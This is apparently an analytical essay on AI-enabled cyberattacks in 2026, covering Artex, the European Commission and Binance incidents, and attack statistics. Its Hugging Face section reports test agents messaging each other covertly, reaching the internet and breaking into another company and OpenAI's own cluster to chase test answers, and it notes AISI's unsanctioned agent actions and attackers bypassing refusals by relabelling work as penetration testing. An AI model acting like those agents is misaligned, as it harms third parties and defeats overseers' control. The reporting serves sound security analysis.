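On May 11, 2026, Google said it had disrupted a criminal group's plan to attack many victims at once through a flaw in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let an attacker get around two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case of its kind. John Hultquist, the chief analyst in Google's threat intelligence arm, said "It's here" of AI-driven hacking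 in a report by Fortune (2026).

SiliconANGLE describes AI building the exploit, while HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* says language models also found the flaw. Neither describes a model acting by itself. People planned the campaign, and their mistakes probably kept the exploit from working properly. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch, and no victims are known.

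Google did not name the product and said little about the attackers or their target. The vendor could confirm that the flaw existed, but probably not that an AI had found it. The case is decent evidence that criminals were trying to use AI to find new flaws by the spring of 2026, but it is almost no evidence of harm, because the attack apparently failed.

### Artex and the European Commission

By the autumn, attackers no longer had to build a system like the one the spies used in violation of Anthropic's rules. Artex is an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and has AI agents pursue a goal that the user describes. A Chinese security engineer released it in the summer of 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that he removed it in October, said that malicious actors had abused it and denied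 responsibility for their crimes. Other people already had copies by then.

In a November 13 alert about Artex, the FBI said that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours and that the tool needed little human input after it was given an objective. Attackers mostly ran it with cheap Chinese models, which did not visibly refuse if the user called the work penetration testing. This fits the worry about open-weight models better than the one about Mythos Preview. The agents were noisy enough to set off defenders' sensors but worked too fast for many defenders to keep up.

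The best-known victim is the European Commission. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the first signs on October 22. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. A spokesman called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), the EU had never before reported an attack that used an AI tool.

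The Commission did not name the tool. *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, had identified it as Artex. No one has said publicly who the attackers were, what they wanted or how much the agents did on their own. "AI-generated" could describe anything from a few automated scans to a complete break-in.

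The ten days of disruption are also an unclear measure of the damage, because the Commission took several services offline itself as "a protective measure". It found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand, though it notified some affected individuals. Hackers had already breached the Commission twice that year, in January and March, before Artex came out. The October attack shows that AI-assisted attackers can disrupt a large government body, but the Commission was evidently vulnerable to other attackers too.

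Other Artex cases did more measurable harm. According to the FBI's alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers stole personal data on about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The FBI also describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise's backup service, in which the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 client organizations, but it doesn't say how many attempts succeeded.

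Officials and companies describe the human role in Artex attacks as small, without measuring it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the notice with the internet addresses, calls Artex one example of a shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks". The FBI uses "super intelligence" as a general term for AI, not as a description of how capable the models are. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of coverage of that notice, says that people still choose the targets and supervise. Anthropic described roughly the same division of labor a year earlier, but the tool is now free to download.

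### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. A day later, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signaled a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking". Binance did not publish its findings until November 3.

Those findings describe five months of patient, mostly old-fashioned work by the attackers, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. They interviewed him several times for a company that didn't exist, then sent him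 a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and moved on to others.

Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argued that the only new thing was the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he listed the other steps, from the fake recruiter to the reused logins, and said, "None of it required a model." Segal has a commercial interest in stories about fake interviews because he sells software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls. But Binance's published account of events supports his argument. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the theft on North Korean hackers, who did not need AI to pose as recruiters.

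Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, disagreed, saying in a clip quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now." His claim explains little about this theft, though it may be true in general. Blaming AI also makes the loss sound less like a lapse by Binance.

The theft is easy to verify because cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers, and the FBI published addresses that the thieves were using (Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies involvement. The evidence for the AI tool's role is Binance's own account, and it is unclear whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems without the tool. AI's effect is less obvious in this case than in any other malicious attack covered here. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about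 $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total. The remaining $3.45 billion far exceeds the known losses from any other case here.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The clearest example of AI agents attacking a real company on their own was an accident. On July 16, 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion.

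OpenAI had been running the models, with their safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The test gave them no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never planned to release. Agents running this model were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. They also got onto the internet and looked for the test's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have.

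Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents then returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

Most of the agents already had the correct answers, which they had worked out from the test's published code. They kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents declined to join in. One wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part.

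People set the task, lowered the safeguards and missed the warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders handling a related outage in early July did not understand what those agents had been doing, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests. But nobody picked Hugging Face as a target or approved any step of the attack, and OpenAI called the agents' conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed".

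This is also the best-corroborated case, because the victim and the company at fault agree on the main facts, unlike in any of the malicious attacks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous agent before it knew whose model was involved. OpenAI then accepted responsibility, even though it had an incentive to play the incident down.

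Three researchers, one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI itself.

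### Why an accident can be better evidence than a test

In a staged test, people pick the target and the goal, and they usually decide where the model starts. AISI, for example, told the models on its Zero Energy range which password hash to recover. A skeptic can therefore ask how much the setup contributed to the result. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents chose the target themselves, the systems were real, and nobody had prepared a way in. The agents were being run in a test whose designers were trying to keep them off the internet.

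The accident is also hard to explain as marketing, because a company that wants to show off its model has less damaging ways to do it than breaking into another company and delaying its own training runs. OpenAI did describe the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which sounds a little like a boast.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI announced the accident, argues that existing tests and expert assessments already implied that such models could do this. Epoch AI was writing with hindsight, but it could point to several earlier benchmark results. If it is right, the accident should change opinions only modestly about what models are able to do, and more about whether a model would attack a stranger's computers unasked, just to do well on a test.

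How well AI agents can attack defended targets is still unclear. Unlike the simulated networks, Hugging Face had people and AI agents watching for intruders. They stopped the attack, but only after the OpenAI agents had spread through several of its systems. The main break-in happened on the weekend of July 11 and 12, when fewer staff may have been at work. Hugging Face also has to process files that strangers upload, which probably gives attackers more openings than they would have at a typical company. The case therefore shows that agents can get into a defended company and do some damage before they are stopped, but not how they would do against a bank.

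Few attackers would have had the same advantages. The agents that drove the incident used an enormous amount of computing and pooled what they learned across many separate runs. OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was assessing its own defenses after the incident, but the models available to ordinary ChatGPT users clearly ran under different conditions.

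### Smaller accidents, counted

The Hugging Face incident was the worst known accident, but there were others. In August 2026, AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent of runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval is roughly 4 to 15 percent.

AISI said how many runs it had examined, while none of the reports of malicious attacks gives a comparable total. The 8 percent rate applies only to those tests, though, and an unsanctioned action is not necessarily a break-in. The rate also probably depends on the tasks. Epoch AI mentions an earlier case in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, and the model tried to get into the testing system itself, which set off a security alert. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the 198 ExploitGym tasks that its models had never solved accounted for 93 percent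 of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The same model might therefore cause more accidents in a test with more impossible tasks.

### The outages that apparently weren't attacks

In November 2026, a run of technical failures looked to some people like the AI attack they had been expecting. Stanton (2026) gives the sequence in *What is ARTEX?*. Microsoft 365 failed on a Thursday. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for hours, and the FBI published its Artex alert. Large banks had problems on Monday, and on Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed disruption to some of its internal systems.

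Officials did not connect any of the outages to Artex, although the timing was suggestive. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. The AP did find an indirect connection to AI, because organizations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had discovered, and hasty patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

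On Monday of that week, hackers carried out a real attack, using a flaw in Optimizely, a service for improving websites, to put malicious code on sites associated with at least 178 organizations, including CNN and Equifax. Anyone who treated all of that week's problems as one event would have counted several ordinary failures as attacks. Large systems fail often enough that a cluster of outages is weak evidence of anything, especially when people are already looking for a culprit.

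### What the cases can establish

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Who vouches for it | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Most of the hands-on work | Chose targets, approved key steps | Anthropic alone | A handful of break-ins; losses unknown |
| Google's criminals, May 2026 | Helped build an exploit, may have found the flaw | Planned the campaign | Google; vendor patched the flaw | None known |
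| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Chose the target and carried out the attack | Set the test, lowered safeguards, missed warnings | Victim, OpenAI and outside investigators | Limited private data taken |
| AISI test runs, August 2026 | 19 unsanctioned actions | Set the tests | AISI | Not known |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Commission; Artex link from an unnamed official | Over ten days of disruption |
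| Binance, October 2026 | Victim's own tool helped with one step | Nearly everything | Binance; FBI on who did it | $6.3 billion, partly frozen |
| Outages, November 2026 | Nothing known | Maintenance and patching in at least one case | Officials and companies | Grounded flights, service failures |

The well-documented Hugging Face case is enough to show that AI agents can break into a real company without human direction. No malicious attack in the table demonstrates the same degree of autonomy, and the two with the most visible consequences, at Binance and the Commission, provide little evidence of what AI added.

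A handful of cases can't show how common such attacks are, because the number of public reports depends on several things besides the number of attacks:

public cases = AI-driven attacks × share noticed × share traced to AI × share disclosed

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that victims notice half of all AI-driven attacks, trace a fifth of those to AI, and disclose a tenth of the attacks they trace. Then 1 attack in 100 becomes public, and five public cases would mean about 500 attacks. If victims disclosed only 1 in 100 of the attacks they traced, the same five cases would mean about 5,000. Public reports can also overstate AI's role, because a company or a headline writer can credit AI with an attack that people mostly carried out.

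The share traced to AI is likely to change quickly. The FBI has told organizations what Artex activity looks like, including that the word "artex" may appear in its network traffic and file names. More victims will now recognize the tool, so reports could rise even if attacks don't. Attackers can also change the name, which would remove the most obvious clue. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, about 90 percent of which first appeared after the developer took the program down, but some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count isn't a reliable measure of attacks either.

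## Attack statistics and the gap between capability and harm

Judging whether AI has made computers less safe overall requires attack totals, not just a few documented break-ins, but the totals for 2026 are vague and sometimes contradictory. By September, attacks had not grown as fast as patches, which had reached a record number. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, and agencies in six other countries had described similar increases by December 1.

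### The rise the NCSC reported

The finding comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Chismon et al., 2026), an NCSC blog post. Organizations in several sectors had told the agency about attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", its term for Artex and similar programs. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some victims suffered outages and that in other cases the attackers gained a foothold for later use.

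The attackers relied on old weaknesses, such as passwords that programmers had accidentally published with their code, unchanged default passwords, and services that required no login. According to the NCSC, their freely available tools gave them "no new capability". Their activity was easy to detect, though Martin reports that the agency warned future frameworks might be stealthier. The NCSC thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

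None of this required a model like Mythos Preview. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said in November that many attackers were using older open models with weak safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). If a model refused, they started a new session and tried again. The autumn rise is therefore poor evidence that criminals had access to the capabilities Anthropic announced in April. It is better evidence that attackers adopt new tools quickly, because Artex came out in July and the NCSC dates the rise from September.

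### What counts as AI-assisted

Other agencies' statements are hard to combine with the NCSC's. The American agency CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents by November but gave no count, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). Switzerland's agency had just confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the break-in. Yet on November 27 the Dutch agency wrote that attackers were already using such tools in most current incidents, according to *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026).

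Attackers probably don't treat Switzerland and the Netherlands that differently. It is more likely that the two agencies look at different sets of incidents or define AI assistance differently. Investigators could call an attack AI-assisted in any of these cases:

- The attacker used AI for anything at all, such as writing a phishing email.
- The victim's systems contain traces of a framework such as Artex.
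- The logs show that an agent chose the steps of the attack itself.

The loosest definition of an AI-enabled attack will soon cover nearly every attack, since most people who work with computers now use AI for something. Applying the strictest definition takes records that many victims don't keep. In February, CrowdStrike said that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). The company was probably counting much more than autonomous agents, since Artex didn't come out until five months later.

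Some figures come from surveys rather than counts of attacks. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 87 percent of security professionals said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. This mostly measures impressions, because the person who receives a phishing message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. Darktrace and CrowdStrike also sell protection against the attacks they describe.

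### Totals for attacks of every kind

Counting all attacks avoids the problem of definition, and two such figures fell. One comes from a survey of 777 Dutch organizations by the bank ABN Amro and the research agency MWM2. *Fewer Dutch firms hit by cyberattacks, but AI threats loom* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the share of small and medium-sized firms that had suffered malware, phishing or a data breach dropped from 72 to 60 percent in a year. The survey, published in June, covered the previous year, so it mainly shows that attacks weren't already surging before Mythos Preview.

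More surprisingly, Britain's NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*, but only 80 in the year to August 2026. That is a 61 percent fall, even though the later year included nearly five months after the Mythos announcement. The earlier year may have been unusual, since its count was more than double the previous year's, and the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. Still, a fall this large would be hard to reconcile with a wave of serious AI attacks before September 2026.

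Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites data from the telecoms company Verizon, which studies thousands of breaches each year. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent the year before. We would expect this rise if AI were helping attackers write exploits, but a share can rise without any increase in attacks. If the number of breaches through software flaws stayed the same and all other breaches fell by 44 percent, the share would also go from 20 to 31 percent.

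Mythos Preview is also unlikely to have caused the rise. Verizon's annual reports usually cover a year that ends in October, so the rise probably came before the model existed. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) notes that the previous Verizon report had already found a 34 percent increase in the exploitation of flaws.

None of these figures measures losses, which can move differently from attacks:

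total loss = attempts × chance of success × average loss per break-in

In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000, for a total loss of $5 million. With AI agents, the criminals make 10,000 attempts on smaller and less carefully chosen targets. Only 1 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $40,000, for a total of $4 million. A company that monitors networks would correctly report ten times as many attacks, an incident responder twice as many break-ins, and an insurer a one-fifth fall in losses.

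Insurers are well placed to fill this gap because they see what victims lost. But the insurance figure Koch cites, Allianz's ranking of cyber incidents as the top global business risk for 2026, reflects what businesses worry about, not what insurers paid out.

A single group can also skew victim counts. CrowdStrike said one Chinese group had used an AI tool to compromise 140 organizations in 11 days (Kapko 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). A few campaigns like that could produce a "marked rise" even if most attackers hadn't changed their methods.

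### The case that harm will come slowly

The best-known argument for slow change is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", but people often misapply it to hacking. It distinguishes what a technology can do from how quickly people adopt it. Before a new ability changes the economy, someone has to build a product around it, companies have to reorganize their work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. So a model that can do a job doesn't immediately put people out of work.

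Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that slow adoption of AI by organizations doesn't imply slow use by attackers, who can cause harm without going through that process. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in resilience.

Their position is therefore stronger than the simplified version, which Artex has largely refuted. Attackers do have some learning to do. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. He is watching for someone to sell ready-made AI attacks as a service, as criminals already do with ransomware. But this delay looks more like months than decades. In May, Koch expected that many more attackers would be able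 to run multi-step campaigns in 18 to 36 months. By late November, Italy's cybersecurity agency said that the frameworks were giving less experienced attackers a reach they had rarely had before.

Kapoor compares AI to fuzzing. Attackers could use fuzzing tools, but software makers ran them on their own code, and the tools ended up helping defenders. AI could also end up helping defenders. A software maker can search its code for flaws and fix them before anyone else sees it, while an attacker usually starts later and may not have the source code.

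Security practitioners reached a similar conclusion from daily experience. In a Reuters analysis that Insurance Journal published in May, Isaac Evans of Semgrep described a "big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything.

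Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official who now works at the security company Halcyon, said that ransomware attacks already took less than an hour and that most threats didn't rely on AI. If criminals are limited mainly by how many victims they can extort, better ways to break in won't lead to many more victims.

These arguments fit the summer's events well, and they fit part of what officials saw in the autumn. In October, an engineer at Google's threat intelligence group said that AI was speeding up existing techniques, not creating "supermalware" (van der Beek (2026), in *5 vragen over de opkomst van ai en cyberaanvallen*). CISA's guide likewise says that the frameworks use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses. But it adds that attackers can now go after more organizations, and familiar methods can do much more damage when used against more targets.

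The practitioners' argument about bottlenecks also has a weakness, because a shortage of people to check and fix flaws hurts defenders more than attackers, who need only one flaw that works. Another obstacle mentioned in the Reuters analysis was that Mythos needed a lot of computing power and a good harness. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street predicted that this problem would be "solved pretty quickly". Two months later, anyone could download Artex, a free harness, and run it with cheap models.

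### The case that attackers will gain more

David Chismon argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated systems do well with clear signals. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may not have been attacked yet.

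Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, because a bad firewall rule or a faulty patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect, while a failed exploit usually does the attacker little harm. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. In a passage Martin quotes, Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defense that causes the same outage, except that "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He advised organizations to start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing reports on new threats for human analysts.

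Chismon and Kapoor are mostly talking about different defenders. A programmer who repairs a flaw gets a clear signal that the fix worked, because the exploit stops working and the program still passes its tests. The comparison with fuzzing therefore holds for software makers. AI can help them a lot with such repairs, and patches did reach record levels. But someone then has to install the patch on a hospital's live network, where a mistake could interrupt patient care, and Chismon's argument applies there. Fuzzing also doesn't address default passwords, which were among the weaknesses attackers used in the autumn.

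Slow patching gives attackers an opening that is easy to calculate:

days exposed = days until the hospital installs the patch − days until attackers have an exploit

If a hospital takes 30 days to install a security fix and attackers take 25 days to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 5 days. If AI lets attackers build the exploit in 2 days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, more than five times as long, even though it installs the fix just as quickly. CrowdStrike reported in August that attackers were getting faster (SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026)). The NCSC had forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

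To test how cheap such an attack can be, the Dutch agency ran Artex with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model whose safety restrictions had been removed. It told Artex to deface a server running a two-month-old version of GitLab, a program that stores companies' source code. According to YAC News, Artex took over the server in about 35 minutes for roughly €2. The timing started only after Artex had identified the GitLab version, which it had struggled to do. The agency tried only one model and two targets, and said results in real attacks were mixed.

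The noise these tools make helps defenders only if someone responds to it. When an attacker broke into a volunteer-run Dutch security group in September, monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Nobody looked at it for more than seven hours, and the attacker stayed in the network for about 26 hours. *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (NCTV, 2026), the Dutch government's annual assessment, concluded that organizations' resilience wasn't growing as fast as the threat.

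Open-weight models could widen that gap. If they trail Mythos Preview by the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025, they will reach its April level between October 2026 and February 2027. That estimate is uncertain, since AISI later found a shorter lag, but in July Kimi K3 was still far behind at exploit development. If the estimate is roughly right, the autumn attacks came before most criminals had anything like Mythos Preview's skill, and attack figures from that period are weak evidence of what will happen once they have it.

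Kapoor and Narayanan also think that rivals can match the best models within months, but they draw a different lesson. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They therefore expect attempts to restrict access to dangerous abilities to fail, and want governments to work on resilience instead. The writer Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, accepts their view of jobs but not of risk, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers didn't foresee. Mythos Preview's hacking skill is a fair example, since Anthropic didn't set out to build it. Unforeseen abilities are hard to prepare for because resilience takes time to build.

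Chismon predicted in September that AI-enabled attacks would grow, and in November his agency said in a post that they had. He co-wrote that post, so it is not independent confirmation. The American, Dutch, Swiss and Italian reports are better support, although agencies share information and all of them had heard of Artex by then.

The two sides may be describing different periods. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes fires dangerous. Organizations that survive would be better protected because they had fixed their old weaknesses. Wiblin also expects computer security to be much better eventually, after what he calls "this intermediate period".

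### What the absence of a disaster shows

Gary Marcus's remark in June that the world had not ended remained true through the summer. Safeguards, hidden break-ins and attackers' slow habits might explain why a real danger had not produced a visible disaster. Wiblin had offered a fourth explanation, that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models and attackers couldn't get access to it.

Later events fit some of these explanations better than others. Attackers' slowness to change their habits explains the quiet summer well, because they took up AI frameworks in the autumn. It's less likely that attacks of that kind were happening undetected, because the agents are so noisy, though careful spies could still have escaped notice. Safeguards and restricted access can explain why nobody has seen criminals use Mythos Preview, but not why criminals didn't do more with open-weight models in the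 spring.

With four explanations available, someone who believes in the danger could excuse any number of quiet months. Marcus and others have reason to be impatient with that. The way around it is to ask how probable a quiet summer was on each view. Suppose that people with the alarmed view would have given it a probability of 0.7, because one or more of Wiblin's reasons might hold, and people with the relaxed view would have given it 0.9:

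likelihood ratio = 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78

A reader who initially gave the alarmed view a 50 percent chance would lower that to about 44 percent. The quiet summer is therefore weak evidence for the skeptics of rapid harm.

Several quiet periods are stronger evidence than one. Four in a row, with the same probabilities each time, would give a ratio of 0.78⁴, or about 0.37, and lower the probability of the alarmed view to 27 percent. This assumes that each period is independent evidence. If break-ins were staying hidden all year, for example, four quiet periods would count for less.

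The autumn was less quiet than the summer. Suppose a report like the NCSC's in November had an 80 percent chance of appearing under the alarmed view and perhaps a 50 percent chance under the relaxed view, because supporters of the relaxed view also expect criminals to use AI tools but don't expect much extra damage. The ratio is then 1.6. Combined with the summer's 0.78, it comes to about 1.24, which means two seasons of evidence have raised this reader's probability for the alarmed view only from 50 to 55 percent. The change is small mainly because a rise of unknown size in a loosely defined kind of attack is compatible with both views.

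"Disaster" also needs a definition in advance. Thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance in October, which is a disaster by most standards, but AI contributed little to it. Someone who counts it as an AI disaster will reach a very different conclusion from someone who doesn't.

### Figures that would separate the two views

Better statistics would be ones for which the alarmed and relaxed views predict clearly different numbers.

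| Figure | Alarmed view predicts | Relaxed view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Time from patch to first attack | Hours or days for many flaws | Little change, except for a few famous flaws |
| Intrusions that use zero-days | A clear rise as open-weight models improve | Few, because old weaknesses are enough |
| Losses, adjusted for reporting | Well above the earlier trend | Close to the earlier trend |

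To measure the time from patch to attack, researchers should track every serious flaw that gets a patch, including those that attackers ignore. Otherwise the average covers only exploited flaws. With patches at record levels, attackers could exploit a few flaws within hours and never touch a growing majority. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws that attackers exploit within a week of the patch.

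The zero-day figure would be the most direct evidence of whether skills like Mythos Preview's had reached attackers. The attack on the Dutch volunteers used two zero-days in a helpdesk program, but the NCSC said the attacks it saw exploited old weaknesses. The share of intrusions that use zero-days could mislead on its own, because it can fall while their number rises. If intrusions rose from 1,000 to 4,000 and those using zero-days rose from 50 to 100, the share would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent.

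Losses matter most and are the hardest to measure, because many victims never report them:

estimated losses = reported losses ÷ share of losses that victims report

If reported losses rise from $10 billion to $15 billion while the share of losses that victims report rises from 20 to 30 percent, estimated total losses are $50 billion in both years. Publicity about Artex could easily raise that share by making victims more willing to come forward. One huge theft can also dominate a year's total, so analysts would need to show the figures with and without cases like Binance.

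## What hacking results imply about other serious AI dangers

Better statistics on losses would settle a good deal about hacking, but they would be no evidence about biological weapons or about AI systems that escape human control. Derek Thompson made that leap in the essay that Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarize it, he started from examples in hacking and biology and worried that AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

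1. AI became good at hacking earlier than people expected.
2. The skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning.
3. The same gains make AI more useful for other dangerous purposes, or harder to control.
4. People should therefore expect those dangers earlier too.

The first step is fairly well supported for exploit development, where Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. But the conclusion requires both the skill and its early arrival to carry over to other dangers. If hacking advanced early for reasons specific to hacking, general progress could still be on schedule, and so could every other danger that depends on it.

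### Where the hacking skill came from

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks and credits its hacking ability to general skills. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but the model's other scores support this account, because training aimed only at hacking would probably not have raised them so much. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, and *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) lists two of them. The score rose from 80.8 to 93.9 percent on SWE-bench, a software repair test, and from 42.3 to 97.6 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

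GPT-5.5's results also suggest that hacking skill follows from general progress. Its scores on many hacking tests are similar to Mythos Preview's, which skeptics cite as a reason to calm down about Mythos Preview. But two companies that train their models separately probably wouldn't reach a similar level within weeks unless the skill came from general progress or both had trained for it.

AI software skills also improved faster than forecasters expected. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. The median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

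Yet when METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though the tasks weren't hard enough to show the model's limits. Forecasters who underestimated this steady but fast trend could easily make the same mistake about any danger that depends on programming. The extra jump in exploit development has no clear counterpart in METR's software results, so it is a poor reason to expect a jump elsewhere.

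Some skeptics doubt that skills transfer far. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that models do well only on tasks close to the ones they trained on, and that small changes to a familiar task can make them fail or cheat. If Mythos Preview had no security training, its exploits are evidence against the strictest version of this view. But exploit development is close to programming, much closer than growing human cells in a dish, so the exploits are consistent with a looser version in which skills transfer only to nearby tasks.

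### Tasks with quick answers

In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, which have a simple test for success, and on open-ended ones. Hacking is verifiable, because attackers get the clear signal of success that Chismon described. Failed attempts also matter little. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, it didn't matter that most runs missed the worst flaw. Clear signals help with training too. Even Kruer thinks that developers have a general recipe for teaching a model almost any specific task, as long as they can define success clearly.

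Open-ended research has no such check, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found agents much weaker at it. The researchers gave agents the questions behind two good AI papers that were not yet public, then asked each paper's authors to grade the agent's attempt like a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, answered criticism by adding caveats, and stopped with more than half of the money unspent. When the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

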